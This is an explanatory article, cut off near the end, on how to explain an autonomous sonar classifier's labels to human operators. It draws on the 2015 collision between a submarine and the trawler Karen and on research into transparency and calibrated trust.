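# Explaining an autonomous classifier's decisions in the terms human experts use

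## The operator, the classifier and the problem of explanation

An autonomous classifier is a system that assigns an object or signal to a class on its own. Some classifiers label skin lesions as benign or malignant, and others label underwater sounds as trawlers or cargo ships. A human operator usually then has to accept the label, reject it or look further, and can choose sensibly only with some idea of why the classifier produced it. One proposal is to find out how human experts make the same classification and explain the machine's decisions in the terms they use. Faye McCabe and Chris Baber, at the University of Birmingham, developed this proposal for passive sonar, which submarine crews use to tell vessels apart by the sounds they make.

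### The collision with the Karen

On the afternoon of 15 April 2015, a submerged Royal Navy submarine was heading south through the Irish Sea at 10 knots. At 15:56 its sonar operators picked up a new contact (a detected vessel or object) slightly to port of dead ahead. Noise from other vessels had hidden it until then. The operators listened to the contact, estimated its shaft speed and propeller layout, and heard no trawl noise, the sound of nets and cables moving through the water or along the seabed. The command team concluded that it was a small merchant vessel, but it was the Karen, a 19-metre wooden trawler with four men aboard, towing a prawn net at 2.8 knots. At 16:05 the submarine passed close to the trawler's stern, caught its gear and dragged it backwards at about 7 knots until one of the towing cables broke. Nobody was hurt. The submarine's crew attributed an odd noise to a lost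 hull tile and learned of the collision about three hours later, according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the collision between the stern trawler Karen* (2016).

The label determined what the submarine did. At its depth it could pass beneath the deepest merchant ship in the area, so a merchant vessel posed no danger, but a trawler's gear reaches the seabed. Navy guidance required the submarine to stay at least 4,000 yards from any possible fishing vessel and to return promptly to periscope depth if it could not.

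The operators chose the label because they heard no trawl noise and inferred that the vessel was not a trawler. The Royal Navy's own review called this reasoning "narrow and over-simplistic" and found that training had probably led sonar teams to expect trawl noise from every vessel engaged in fishing. The inference was weak because position data showed 61 fishing vessels in the area and only seven merchant vessels, including a ferry. If all 61 were trawling and merchant vessels never make trawl noise, a contact with no audible trawl noise is more likely to be a merchant vessel only if fewer than 7 of the 61 trawlers, about 11 per cent, go unheard. The operators would therefore have had to hear the gear of roughly nine trawlers in ten, in water so noisy that the Marine Accident Investigation Branch thought it impossible for them to work through each contact methodically.

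The investigators also saw confirmation bias in the command team, which wanted the vessels it detected to be merchant vessels, since those were safe. That finding deserves some caution because the Navy refused the investigators access to the crew, and they relied largely on a declassified summary of the Navy's review. But the same inference had gone wrong before. In 1990 the crew of HMS Trenchant took the absence of trawl noise to mean that nobody was fishing, and the submarine caught the gear of the trawler Antares, killing all four fishermen.

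The Karen accident involved no autonomous classifier, but it is relevant to machine support because people made the error and nothing in the control room challenged them. Fay, Stanton and Roberts point out in *All at Sea with User Interfaces* that the sonar system does not check an operator's classification, even where it might be able to. In *Classifying Vessels Using Broadband Sonar*, McCabe, Baber and Stone (2020) used the official accident report and an interview with one expert to suggest designs for artificially intelligent support, built on historical data that fishing vessels had transmitted by satellite. One accident and one interview can provide ideas for a system but no evidence that it would work. Still, the suggestion addresses a real gap, because a record of which vessels usually work those grounds in April would have been strong evidence against the mistaken classification.

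### What passive sonar gives the analyst

Passive sonar only listens. Underwater microphones called hydrophones pick up sound, and a processor sorts it by direction. The broadband display adds up energy across a wide range of frequencies and plots it by bearing, one line for each moment. Each new line pushes the older ones down the screen, which is why sonar crews call the display a waterfall. A vessel appears as a streak that drifts sideways as its bearing changes. The analyst can also listen along a single bearing through headphones.

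Aaron Amick, a retired US Navy sonarman, describes the routine in TWZ's *How Submarine Sonarmen Tirelessly Hunt For Enemies They Can’t Even See*. The operator forms a first impression on hearing the contact (merchant, trawler, warship or sea life), then spends 30 to 45 seconds working out the engine, pumps and propeller, which confirms or changes that impression. A narrowband display helps by splitting the sound into its separate frequencies, and another display recovers the slow beat of the propeller from the broadband noise, so that the operator can count shafts and blades.

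Several things make the result uncertain. A loud vessel can mask a quieter one on a similar bearing. Sound reflects off the surface and the seabed, and a ship's noise changes with its state of repair. Below periscope depth, the crew cannot check the result by periscope, by radar or against the identity signals that ships broadcast by radio.

Nor does passive sonar measure distance. It gives a bearing, and the crew has to infer range, course and speed by trying out combinations until one fits the way the bearing has moved. This is target motion analysis. A slow vessel close by and a fast one further off can produce the same bearings, so the crew needs some other handle on speed, and the usual one is the propeller:

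speed in knots = shaft revolutions per minute ÷ turns per knot

Turns per knot is the shaft rate, in revolutions per minute, for each knot of speed. Fay and colleagues explain that operators take it from a database of classified vessels or estimate it from the type of vessel, so they classify the vessel before they work out its speed. At trawling speed the Karen's shaft turned at between 213 and 240 revolutions per minute, or about 80 for each knot. A shaft rate of 224 gives a speed of 2.8 knots at 80 turns per knot, but 10 knots at 22.4 turns per knot, a value chosen here only for illustration.

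The Marine Accident Investigation Branch plotted the Karen's bearings and found that they fitted both a trawler at 2.8 knots and a more distant merchant vessel at 10 knots, even though the submarine had turned to narrow the possibilities. Classifying the Karen as a merchant vessel therefore produced a wrong position that looked reasonable for a merchant vessel. An operator who receives only a label and a track is unlikely to notice such an error, because the two appear to support each other.

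### Classifier, operator and team

Sorting ships by ear is slow and takes long training, and engineers have been trying to automate it. Kataja and Pirttikangas describe one attempt in *Classification of ships from underwater sound using a deep learning network*. A deep learning network is a program that adjusts a very large number of internal weights until its outputs match a set of labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rules it ends up applying. According to Amick, algorithms on submarines already flag possible targets, and the sonar team verifies them.

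Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, reserve "autonomous" for technology with some authority to direct its own actions and some capacity to cope with situations its designers did not foresee. They use "automation" for technology that does a narrow job within preset limits. By that standard, a program that only labels contacts is closer to automation. It is autonomous only in that it assigns labels without a human, but that is enough to leave the operator with labels they did not assign.

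A human-autonomy team consists of people and at least one autonomous system that depend on each other's work to reach a shared goal. Mutual dependence is the usual test for distinguishing a team from a person using a tool. Lyons and colleagues also require agency, communication, shared mental models, and a way for the human to understand what the machine intends. The scoping review *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* includes an element of social bonding.

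Experimenters have been less strict. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team and doubted whether findings transfer from one type to another. According to *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026), nearly half of this literature concerns an assistant, where one person and one machine take turns and the person is in command. A sonar operator with a classifier fits that type most closely, so results from a video game in which several players and an AI act at once, for example, are weaker evidence about the sonar room.

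Researchers disagree about whether "teammate" is the right word for such a machine, and the disagreement has consequences for design. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) sets out the case made by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who wants designers to drop the word and think of powerful, tool-like appliances. He argues that talk of teammates blurs responsibility and encourages designers to imitate human sociability when they should aim for control and predictable results. Lyons and colleagues reply, in effect, that when people cannot predict what a machine will do, they have to attribute goals and abilities to it in order to work with it, and human habits of cooperation then become useful. Users lean towards Shneiderman's view. In a survey that Lyons and colleagues cite, about a third of workers regarded the "intelligent" technology they worked with as a teammate, and the review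 *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reports that people tend to see AI as a subordinate.

The submarine example also supports Shneiderman on responsibility. Once the submarine dives, its commanding officer is solely responsible for avoiding collisions, and no classifier can share that duty. But whatever people call the classifier, an operator with 36 other vessels within ten miles, as on the day of the Karen accident, cannot recheck every label and will depend on it for some of them.

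### What an explanation can look like

In this setting, an explanation is information for the operator about why the classifier produced a particular label. A fact about the vessel, such as "Merchant ships often have four-bladed propellers", may be true and useful, but it does not show whether the blade count affected the classifier's output.

In a hypothetical example, the classifier labels a contact on a crowded fishing ground as a merchant vessel. The contact is really a trawler, but a cargo ship on nearly the same bearing is drowning out the noise of the trawler's gear.

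At a minimum, the display could add a confidence figure, such as "merchant vessel, 78 per cent". A low figure might prompt the operator to look again, but it doesn't show where to look or why the classifier chose that label.

A saliency map goes further by highlighting the parts of an input that most affected the classifier's output. If the input is a spectrogram, which plots the strength of each frequency over time, the map might highlight a band around 60 hertz. The analyst then knows which frequencies mattered but still has to work out whether the sound came from a propeller, a pump or another ship nearby.

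The display could leave the new recording unmarked and offer an archived one that the classifier treats as similar, from a contact that later proved to be a coastal freighter. Analysts can play both and judge the likeness by ear, which is a natural task for them. But the classifier may measure likeness quite differently. It can treat two recordings as similar because both contain hum from the same hydrophone.

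The display could also list named features and the weight each carried: regular beat, single shaft, four blades, trawl noise absent. For this contact, the list is the most useful form so far, provided it is accurate. If the absence of trawl noise carried most of the weight, an analyst who knows how crowded the water is has a specific reason to doubt the label. A sentence such as "merchant vessel, because the beat is regular and there is no trawl noise" gives much the same content and is easier to read. But it usually omits the weights, and the reader cannot check by listening whether those features led to the label.

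### Reasons in the expert's own terms

An explanation in the form of a list or a sentence needs a vocabulary, which McCabe (2024), in *Future human-system interaction techniques to influence perceived trust*, takes from the experts. Interviews with sonar analysts identify the constructs they use to tell contacts apart. A construct is a quality with two opposite ends, such as regular beat and irregular beat. A display called VINAS, introduced in *Feature perception in broadband sonar analysis* (2021), then uses these constructs to explain the classifier's decision, so that the operator can evaluate how well the classifier is performing.

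*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* describes the opposite approach, which captures how operators make decisions and uses this to bring the machine's threat assessments into line with theirs. McCabe proposes working on the explanation instead. This is practical because analysts already know what a regular beat is, can follow the display without a course in machine learning, and can put on headphones and check.

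The classifier may not have such reasons to give. A network trained on recordings learns whatever separates the classes in those recordings, which may not be anything an analyst would name. Suppose the network in the invented case had responded to the cargo ship's hum at 60 hertz. A display reading "regular beat, no trawl noise" would correctly describe what the analyst can hear and would sound like a colleague's reasoning, but it would omit the actual cause of the error. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reports what caused the output, and using the experts' terms is not enough alone to make an explanation faithful.

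A faithful explanation also might not help the operator catch the error. In the Karen incident, the submarine's command team already took silence to mean a merchant vessel. If a classifier had learned the same rule from the same kind of analyst, and a display had reported that rule accurately, the team would have seen its own reasoning repeated and probably felt surer of the wrong label. Operators need calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the classifier's reliability in the case at hand. Experiments have to determine whether familiar reasons produce calibrated trust or only agreement.

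## What an operator needs to know about a classification

A designer has to decide what an explanation should contain before choosing its words. A confidence figure, a list of features and an archived recording each give different information, and an operator with dozens of contacts has time for only some of it.

### What the system is doing, why, and what should happen next

One widely used account is based on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, applied the same division to information about a machine. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers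 its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers its predictions, their chance of success and their uncertainty.

Chen and colleagues developed their model with robots and planning software in mind, so it fits a classifier imperfectly. The label belongs to level 1 and the features behind it to level 2. Level 3 is less obvious because a classifier doesn't plan, but a class does imply behaviour. A merchant vessel on passage usually holds its course and speed, while a trawler may turn repeatedly as it works a ground. For each label, a display could show how the bearing and propeller beat should change over the next ten minutes, and the operator could compare this with what happens. The operator doesn't need to know how the classifier works to make this check, but it fails when the expected observations are the same under both labels, as they were for the Karen's bearings.

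Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues do not think an operator always needs all three of their own levels. An operator who is short of time may manage with the proposed action and its predicted outcome. This is reasonable for a robot's route, which the operator can judge by where the robot ends up. It is riskier for a vessel's class, because a submerged crew may not discover a wrong label until it is too late. The level 2 reasons are then one of the few things the operator can check in time.

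### When the classifier should not answer

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), started from the qualities of a good explanation. Their four principles are:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
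- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so even a false and unintelligible reason would satisfy it. Under the meaningful principle, quality depends on the reader, so a sonar analyst and a software engineer need different explanations of the same label. Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, since a classifier can produce the right label while the display gives the wrong reason for it.

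Knowledge limits are the most useful addition for sonar. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple and should report that it found no bird. Many neural networks cannot do this without an added mechanism, because their confidence scores for the classes they have learned must add up to 100 per cent. A network that has learned only merchant vessels and trawlers may therefore give one of them 95 per cent even when the sound comes from a drilling platform. High confidence does not show that the input is familiar, so the operator needs a separate warning when it isn't.

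In such cases Phillips and colleagues would have the system withhold a label. An unlabelled contact remains a possible fishing vessel, so a submarine's crew must keep clear of it. If the classifier rarely gave a label, a crew in busy waters would have to try to avoid almost everything.

### Why this class and not that one

Philosophers and psychologists who study explanation have long argued that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. On a fishing ground, "Why is it a merchant vessel?" probably means "Why a merchant vessel and not a trawler?" An analyst who suspects a warship could ask the same question and need a different answer. These are contrastive questions, and probability theory shows what a good answer to one has to contain. If the features are independent of one another within each class, then:

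odds of merchant over trawler after listening = odds before listening × the likelihood ratio of each feature

The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing a feature from a merchant vessel divided by the probability of hearing it from a trawler. If both classes produce a regular beat equally often, its ratio is 1 and it doesn't favor either class, however clearly the analyst hears it. A contrastive explanation can leave the beat out, which makes the explanation shorter and more relevant.

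*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier experiment by Lim and colleagues in which explaining why a system behaved as it did improved both understanding and trust, while explaining why it did not behave in some other way improved only understanding. Phillips and colleagues also note that people can find "why" easier to follow than "why not". These results suggest that the display should begin with why the system chose its classification. It can still mention the alternative, because "merchant vessel rather than trawler, since there is no trawl noise" answers both questions.

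Choosing which alternative to show the operator also takes some care, because the second most probable class may be harmless while a less probable one is dangerous. Suppose a classifier gives 80 per cent to a cargo ship, 15 per cent to a tanker and 5 per cent to a trawler. A submarine can pass safely beneath either merchant ship, but a trawler's nets could snag and sink it, so the operator needs to see the trawler as well as the tanker.

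### A list for one contact

The table lists what the operator needs to know in the earlier hypothetical case, where a cargo ship's noise masked a trawler and the classifier labelled the trawler a merchant vessel. The traffic is from the day of the Karen accident, and the other details are invented.

| Item | For this contact | Decision it serves | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Merchant vessel | Whether to pass beneath or keep clear | The operator classifies every contact from scratch and falls behind |
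| Nearest rival | Trawler | What to listen for next | The operator confirms features that both classes share |
| Features for and against each | No trawl noise favours merchant; repeated turns favour trawler; regular beat fits both | Whether to accept the reasoning | One weak feature carries the decision unnoticed |
| Confidence | 78 per cent | Whether to act now or spend more time | The operator treats a close call as settled |
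| Quality of the input | Louder ship on nearly the same bearing | Whether to turn the submarine or wait for a clearer recording | The operator takes a masked sound for an absent one |
| How common each class is | 61 fishing vessels, 7 merchant vessels | How much evidence to require | The operator accepts an unusual class on ordinary evidence |
| Likeness to the training data | Few recordings from crowded water | Whether to use the label at all | The operator relies on a confident guess about an unfamiliar sound |

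These items affect one another, and the quality of the recording matters most for features that are missing. Suppose that merchant vessels never make trawl noise and that, in quiet water, an analyst would hear a trawler's gear nine times in ten. Hearing no trawl noise has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10, in favour of a merchant vessel. If the cargo ship's noise leaves the gear audible only one time in ten, the ratio falls to 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, and hearing no trawl noise provides almost no evidence. A display that reads "trawl noise: absent" in both conditions would mislead the operator. It needs a third entry besides "present" and "absent", such as "could not be heard".

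The confidence figure depends just as heavily on local traffic. Suppose the classifier learned from equal numbers of merchant vessels and trawlers, and that its 78 per cent is correct for that mixture. The recording then favours a merchant vessel by 0.78 ÷ 0.22, or about 3.5 to 1. With 7 merchant vessels and 61 fishing vessels in the area, the odds before listening are 7 to 61. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.41, or a 29 per cent chance that the contact is a merchant vessel. The trawler has become the better bet, although nothing about the recording has changed. (The calculation treats every fishing vessel as a trawler and every vessel in the area as equally likely to be the contact.)

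An operator can make this correction only if the display shows whether the classifier has already made it. If the 78 per cent already accounts for local traffic, correcting it again would count the same evidence twice. The safest design probably shows both the result from the recording alone and the result with local traffic included.

There is some evidence that information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helps people classify targets. Helldin, Ohlander and colleagues studied operators who identified targets with the help of an automated classifier in *Transparency of Automated Combat Classification* (2014). According to a later review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), the information helped the operators classify more targets correctly, but they also took longer to decide and had a higher workload.

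### How much to show

Showing seven items for each of the 36 vessels around the submarine in the Karen accident would take 252 entries, many of them changing by the minute. No operator could read them all, so the designer has to find out which information is worth showing.

Experiments on the three-level model suggest that showing more information can improve performance. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked participants to direct unmanned vehicles using software that recommended two plans for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. They performed best when the software displayed plans, reasons and predictions together, and they took no longer and reported no greater workload than when it displayed less. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency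 and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a near-replication by Stowers and colleagues, in which participants also performed best with the fullest display but responded more slowly. The participants were college students choosing between plans, so the results may not carry over to trained analysts who must judge a stream of contacts.

The same review describes a pair of experiments in which participants guided a convoy while a program called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw the reason with the age of the report, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". When participants knew little about the alternative route, the reason improved their choices and made them less likely to accept bad advice. Adding the age of the report lowered performance to about the level of the group that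 saw no reason. When participants had information about both routes, reasons helped little and seemed to hurt people who were prone to complacency.

Two extra words probably didn't overload anyone. The reviewers suggest that the age of the report was hard to interpret, since after an hour the fog might or might not have lifted. "78 per cent" is also hard to interpret if the operator doesn't know which mixture of vessels it is based on. Either figure needs a short explanation of what it means for the decision, and if there is no room for one, the display may be better without the figure.

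Chiyah Garcia and colleagues tested the amount of explanation more directly, with people who knew the machines well. An expert watched recorded missions of autonomous underwater vehicles and explained aloud what the vehicles were doing and why. The researchers turned this commentary into a tree of possible reasons, with general reasons near the top and details further down. When a user typed a question such as "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?", the program compared the tree with the mission's state and history. It then listed the reasons that fitted, each with high, medium or low confidence. The reasons came from the expert's account of the vehicle's behaviour rather than from the vehicle's own software.

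The study divided 21 participants who worked with software for such vehicles into three groups of seven. Everyone watched the same three missions, but one group's explanations gave several reasons in full detail, another's gave a single detailed reason, and the last group's gave several reasons in brief. One brief reason was "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix", and the detailed version added that this was at the start of a survey, to improve the quality of the data. Participants rated the explanations on scales from 1 to 7.

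| Average rating | Several reasons, detailed | One reason, detailed | Several reasons, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Helped me understand what they were doing | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Worth reading | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Satisfaction | 5.56 | 5.51 | 6.06 |

Several brief reasons did best on every row, although only the differences in understanding were statistically significant. Trust was instead highest with several detailed reasons, but those differences were not significant. In one mission, the most likely reason changed between the first answer and the second, which may explain why a single reason did badly. Participants who had seen only one reason saw the program replace it with another, while those who had seen the full list already knew about the alternative. A sonar display should therefore show the trawler while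 it is still the less likely class, so that a later change of label does not surprise the operator.

The finding is weaker than its significance test makes it look. Participants rated how much the explanations helped them understand, but their understanding was not tested. The test statistic for the combined understanding score was 17.8, close to the maximum possible for 21 people in three equal groups. A value that high would require almost no overlap between the groups, yet their averages were 5.9, 5.3 and 5.0, with standard deviations of about 1. The analysis probably treated repeated ratings from the same person as ratings from different people, which exaggerates the certainty of the result. An earlier study by Kulesza and colleagues, on song recommendations, supported giving several reasons in full detail, but its users were not specialists and it was too small for statistical tests.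 Both studies support giving several reasons but differ on how much detail to include, perhaps because specialists already know most of it.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, tried to put the balance between understanding and effort into mathematical form. They used a method that looks for the simplified description that maximises

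I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

Here X is the original detail, Z is the simplified description, and Y is what the reader needs to predict. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The first term rewards informative descriptions and the second penalises complex ones. A larger β produces a simpler description, which would suit an operator with more contacts to watch.

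In a test of this idea, participants used coloured maps that simplified a grid of 25 squares, each with its own value, into one to eight regions (at most 3 bits). They ranked features by importance, drew the best path across the grid and rated their workload. Fifty-one people finished, and the analysis excluded six. Participants understood the values less well when the map allowed less accurate predictions of them, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.97. Workload rose with map complexity when the values were scattered at random (a correlation of 0.53). When the values changed smoothly across the grid, the correlation was only 0.23 and not statistically significant, though an analysis of both grids together did find an effect.

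Some of the maps divided the grid into vertical strips that had little to do with the values. These maps were as complex as better ones but much less useful for prediction. A sonar display that groups sounds by frequency band could have the same flaw if the operator needs to separate trawlers from merchant vessels. An analyst's construct, such as the regularity of the beat, may compress the sound better, provided it separates those classes. The experiment cannot settle that, because its participants solved a puzzle online with no time limit and did not classify anything.

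### Before, during and after a mission

Much of what an operator needs to know stays the same from one contact to the next, so it can be left off a crowded display. Chen and colleagues cite earlier advice that operators should know a system's purpose, process and performance, along with its past record. A sonar crew can learn most of this before sailing, including which classes the system covers, where its training recordings came from, and which vessels it confuses. The most useful figure might be how often it has labelled a trawler as a merchant vessel when a louder ship was nearby. The crew also needs a forecast of local traffic, which changes with the season and the fishing ground.

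This division of information over time may also resolve an apparent disagreement about experts. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) treats pilots and operators of advanced military systems as a separate category who need more technical depth than ordinary users. The specialists in the underwater-vehicle study, however, rated brief explanations highest. Both can be right if operators study the detail in training and then need only short reminders on watch.

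During the mission, the interface could show each contact's label, the most dangerous plausible alternative and the one or two features that separate them. Daronnat et al. (2022) found that explanations describing a situation had a more positive effect on participants than those prescribing what to do. This favours "no trawl noise heard, louder ship on the same bearing" over "treat as merchant vessel". The rest of the explanation can appear on request, which is one of Kong and colleagues' options for interface design.

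Information available on request helps only an operator who already doubts the classification, and the command team in the Karen accident seems to have had no doubts. The system should therefore show three warnings automatically: that another sound may be masking the contact, that the label is unusual for the area, and that the recording is unlike the training data. These warnings need sensible thresholds, because operators would soon ignore them if they appeared on every contact.

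Reviewers need a record of what the operator heard, saw and did at the time, including the sound, the label, the confidence figure, the explanation on the screen, the software version and anything the operator opened or overrode. Rerunning the classifier later is a poor substitute if an update has changed its output. The review should also cover contacts that caused no trouble. If a submarine's classifier labels a trawler a merchant vessel and the submarine passes it at a safe distance, nobody on board will notice the mistake. Analysts ashore can find it later by comparing the label with the positions that fishing vessels transmit, and can add it to the record that the next crew studies before sailing.

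## Transparency and calibrated trust

An explanation helps if it leads the operator to accept a classifier's right labels and question its wrong ones, which may mean accepting fewer labels overall. Designers often justify transparency by arguing that it builds trust, but an operator who trusts a classifier more will tend to accept more of its labels, including some wrong ones.

### Trust and reliance

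Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. A submarine's crew is both uncertain and vulnerable when it classifies a contact.

Reliance is what the operator does, such as accepting the label and passing beneath the vessel. Trust makes reliance more likely, but other factors also affect it. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, cite earlier research in which a heavy workload led people to use automation even when they had little trust in it. Self-confidence makes reliance less likely. Lee and See describe a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system, although the system was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

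A questionnaire about trust can therefore be a poor guide to what people will do. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while people who scored low caught 18.7 per cent, the opposite of what anyone would probably have predicted from the questionnaires alone.

Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information that people base their trust on. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it has done it, such as how often a classifier has recognised trawlers. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. An explanation of a single label mainly gives information about process, so the crew has to learn about performance and purpose before sailing. People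 also infer what they haven't been told, so a crew that has seen many correct labels may assume the reasoning behind them was sound.

### What calibration requires

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Too much trust leads to over-reliance. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Too little trust leads to under-reliance, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

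Trust can match capability on average and still be wrong in almost every case. Suppose a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time in quiet water and 65 per cent in crowded water, and the crew spends equal time in each. An operator who always expects 80 per cent accuracy is right on average but trusts the classifier too little in quiet water and too much in crowded water. An operator deciding about a single contact therefore also needs the two requirements that Lee and See add to calibration. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how closely that trust follows a particular function or moment.

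Most measures of trust miss these distinctions because they cover the system as a whole. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) measured trust much more often. Twelve participants looked for troop movements in simulated satellite data with a simulated autonomous system. The system was right 67 per cent of the time in some sessions and 84 per cent in others, and participants did not know which. They could open any of its classifications, inspect three pieces of data and agree or disagree. The task paused every 45 seconds for them to rate their trust on a slider. Each participant completed four sessions, and the group gave 2,304 ratings in total.

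The researchers also recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements and two kinds of brain signal. They combined these with mouse clicks and background surveys in a statistical model that predicted the ratings. The model accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation on trials they had held back, with a typical error of 13 per cent of the scale. It did worse on people whose data had not been used to build it.

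The system also used terse language in some sessions and natural language in others. Rindfuss and colleagues called this difference "explainability", although the wording concerned only how confident the system was. They did not report whether it changed participants' trust or accuracy. The study shows that researchers can follow trust from minute to minute, though this takes a good deal of equipment. It doesn't show whether the trust was justified. If a system on a submarine could detect a sudden fall in an operator's trust, it would still need a way to check whether the classifier had just become less reliable.

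### One hundred contacts

Counting the labels an operator accepts and rejects is a more direct test. In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 100 contacts and gets 80 right. The operator either accepts each label or rejects it and classifies the contact afresh, with 60 per cent accuracy. The table compares the results with no explanation and with each of two possible explanations.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Discriminating explanation |
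|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (of 80) | 76 | 80 | 76 |
| Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | 14 | 18 | 6 |
| All labels accepted | 90 | 98 | 82 |
| Contacts classified afresh | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Correct among those | 6 | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| Correct in total | 82 | 81.2 | 86.8 |

The persuasive explanation would look like a success in a study that measured acceptance, and probably in one that measured trust. With it, the operator accepts every correct label, but the team classifies slightly fewer contacts correctly. The discriminating explanation lowers acceptance from 90 labels to 82 and produces almost five more correct classifications.

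If R is the number of right labels accepted, W the number of wrong labels accepted and h the operator's accuracy when classifying afresh, then:

correct classifications = R + h(100 − R − W)

Accepting one more right label adds 1 − h to the total, or 0.4 here, while accepting one more wrong label subtracts h, or 0.6. An explanation that only makes people accept more labels must therefore add at least three right acceptances for every two wrong ones to avoid doing harm. The required ratio rises with the operator's skill, reaching four to one for an analyst who is right 80 per cent of the time.

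The formula treats all errors alike, although mistaking a trawler for a merchant vessel is far more dangerous than the reverse. If the four extra wrong labels accepted under the persuasive explanation include trawlers labelled as merchant vessels, they matter far more than the loss of 0.8 correct classifications suggests.

### From transparency to better decisions

The argument that transparency produces calibrated trust has four premises:

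1. The operator sees the classifier's reasons.
2. The operator can tell good reasons from bad ones.
3. The operator can do this before having to act.
4. The operator accepts or rejects each label accordingly.

Even if all four are true, the team will make better decisions only if bad reasons accompany wrong labels more often than right ones. Suppose the operator finds fault with the reasons for one label in ten, whether the label is right or wrong. Of 100 contacts, the operator then accepts 72 right labels and 18 wrong ones, and reclassifies the other ten, getting six right. The team gets 78 right, two fewer than the classifier alone. This can happen if the classifier responds to a cue that sounds irrelevant but works, or gives a sensible reason that does not apply to the contact, as the absence of trawl noise did not apply to the Karen.

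Operators may not notice the reasons even when the display shows them. Lee and See review experiments in which people who only monitored automation noticed almost all of its failures, while people with other tasks missed more of them. The same pattern appeared with highly experienced pilots and infrequent faults. An operator using a reliable classifier on a busy watch works under these conditions, with many other tasks and little experience of wrong labels. The displayed reasons might also be unfaithful to how the classifier actually reached its decision.

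Telling good reasons from bad takes expertise, and the way reasons are presented can distort that judgment. Lee and See found that more realistic images increased both trust in a target-detection aid and reliance on its cues, and that pilots were more likely to follow advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures, although neither realism nor detail made the advice more accurate. A fluent explanation in sonar analysts' own vocabulary could have the same effect, although analysts can check parts of it by listening.

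Time is an even tighter limit. At Aaron Amick's 30 to 45 seconds per contact, checking the reasons for all 36 vessels near the submarine in the Karen accident would take 18 to 27 minutes, but the submarine hit the trawler's gear nine minutes after detecting the trawler. Lee and See advise designers to match the amount of information to the time available for the decision. In practice, the operator can check only a few explanations and needs a way to choose them.

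Operators who judge a classifier's reasons correctly may still not adjust their reliance case by case. Lee and See report that trust depends heavily on a system's worst behaviour, and that an unreliable start lowers trust even after the system improves. An operator who remembers one alarming mistake may reject good labels for the rest of the patrol. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one, and people kept using faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. A crew that knows a classifier misses trawlers close to louder ships can be wary in those cases and rely on it elsewhere.

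### Disclosing the classifier's limits

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of advance warning helps people without expertise. (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence.) In the study, 418 adults in the UK evaluated a classifier that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles. Each participant saw 15 images, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score showing how closely the image resembled the training data, and a saliency map. Participants who best estimated the system's accuracy received a bonus.

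Before the task, one group saw no example predictions. Other groups saw a confident prediction, an uncertain one or both. The last group saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. For each of the 15 images, participants then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy from 0 to 100.

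The group that learned about this weakness trusted the predictions more than the group that saw no examples, with average ratings of about 73 and 67. The warning may have raised trust, because people sometimes take frankness as a sign of quality, but the examples could also have raised it. Another group saw the same two examples without the warning, so comparing it with the warned group isolates the warning's effect. The difference between those two groups was not statistically significant.

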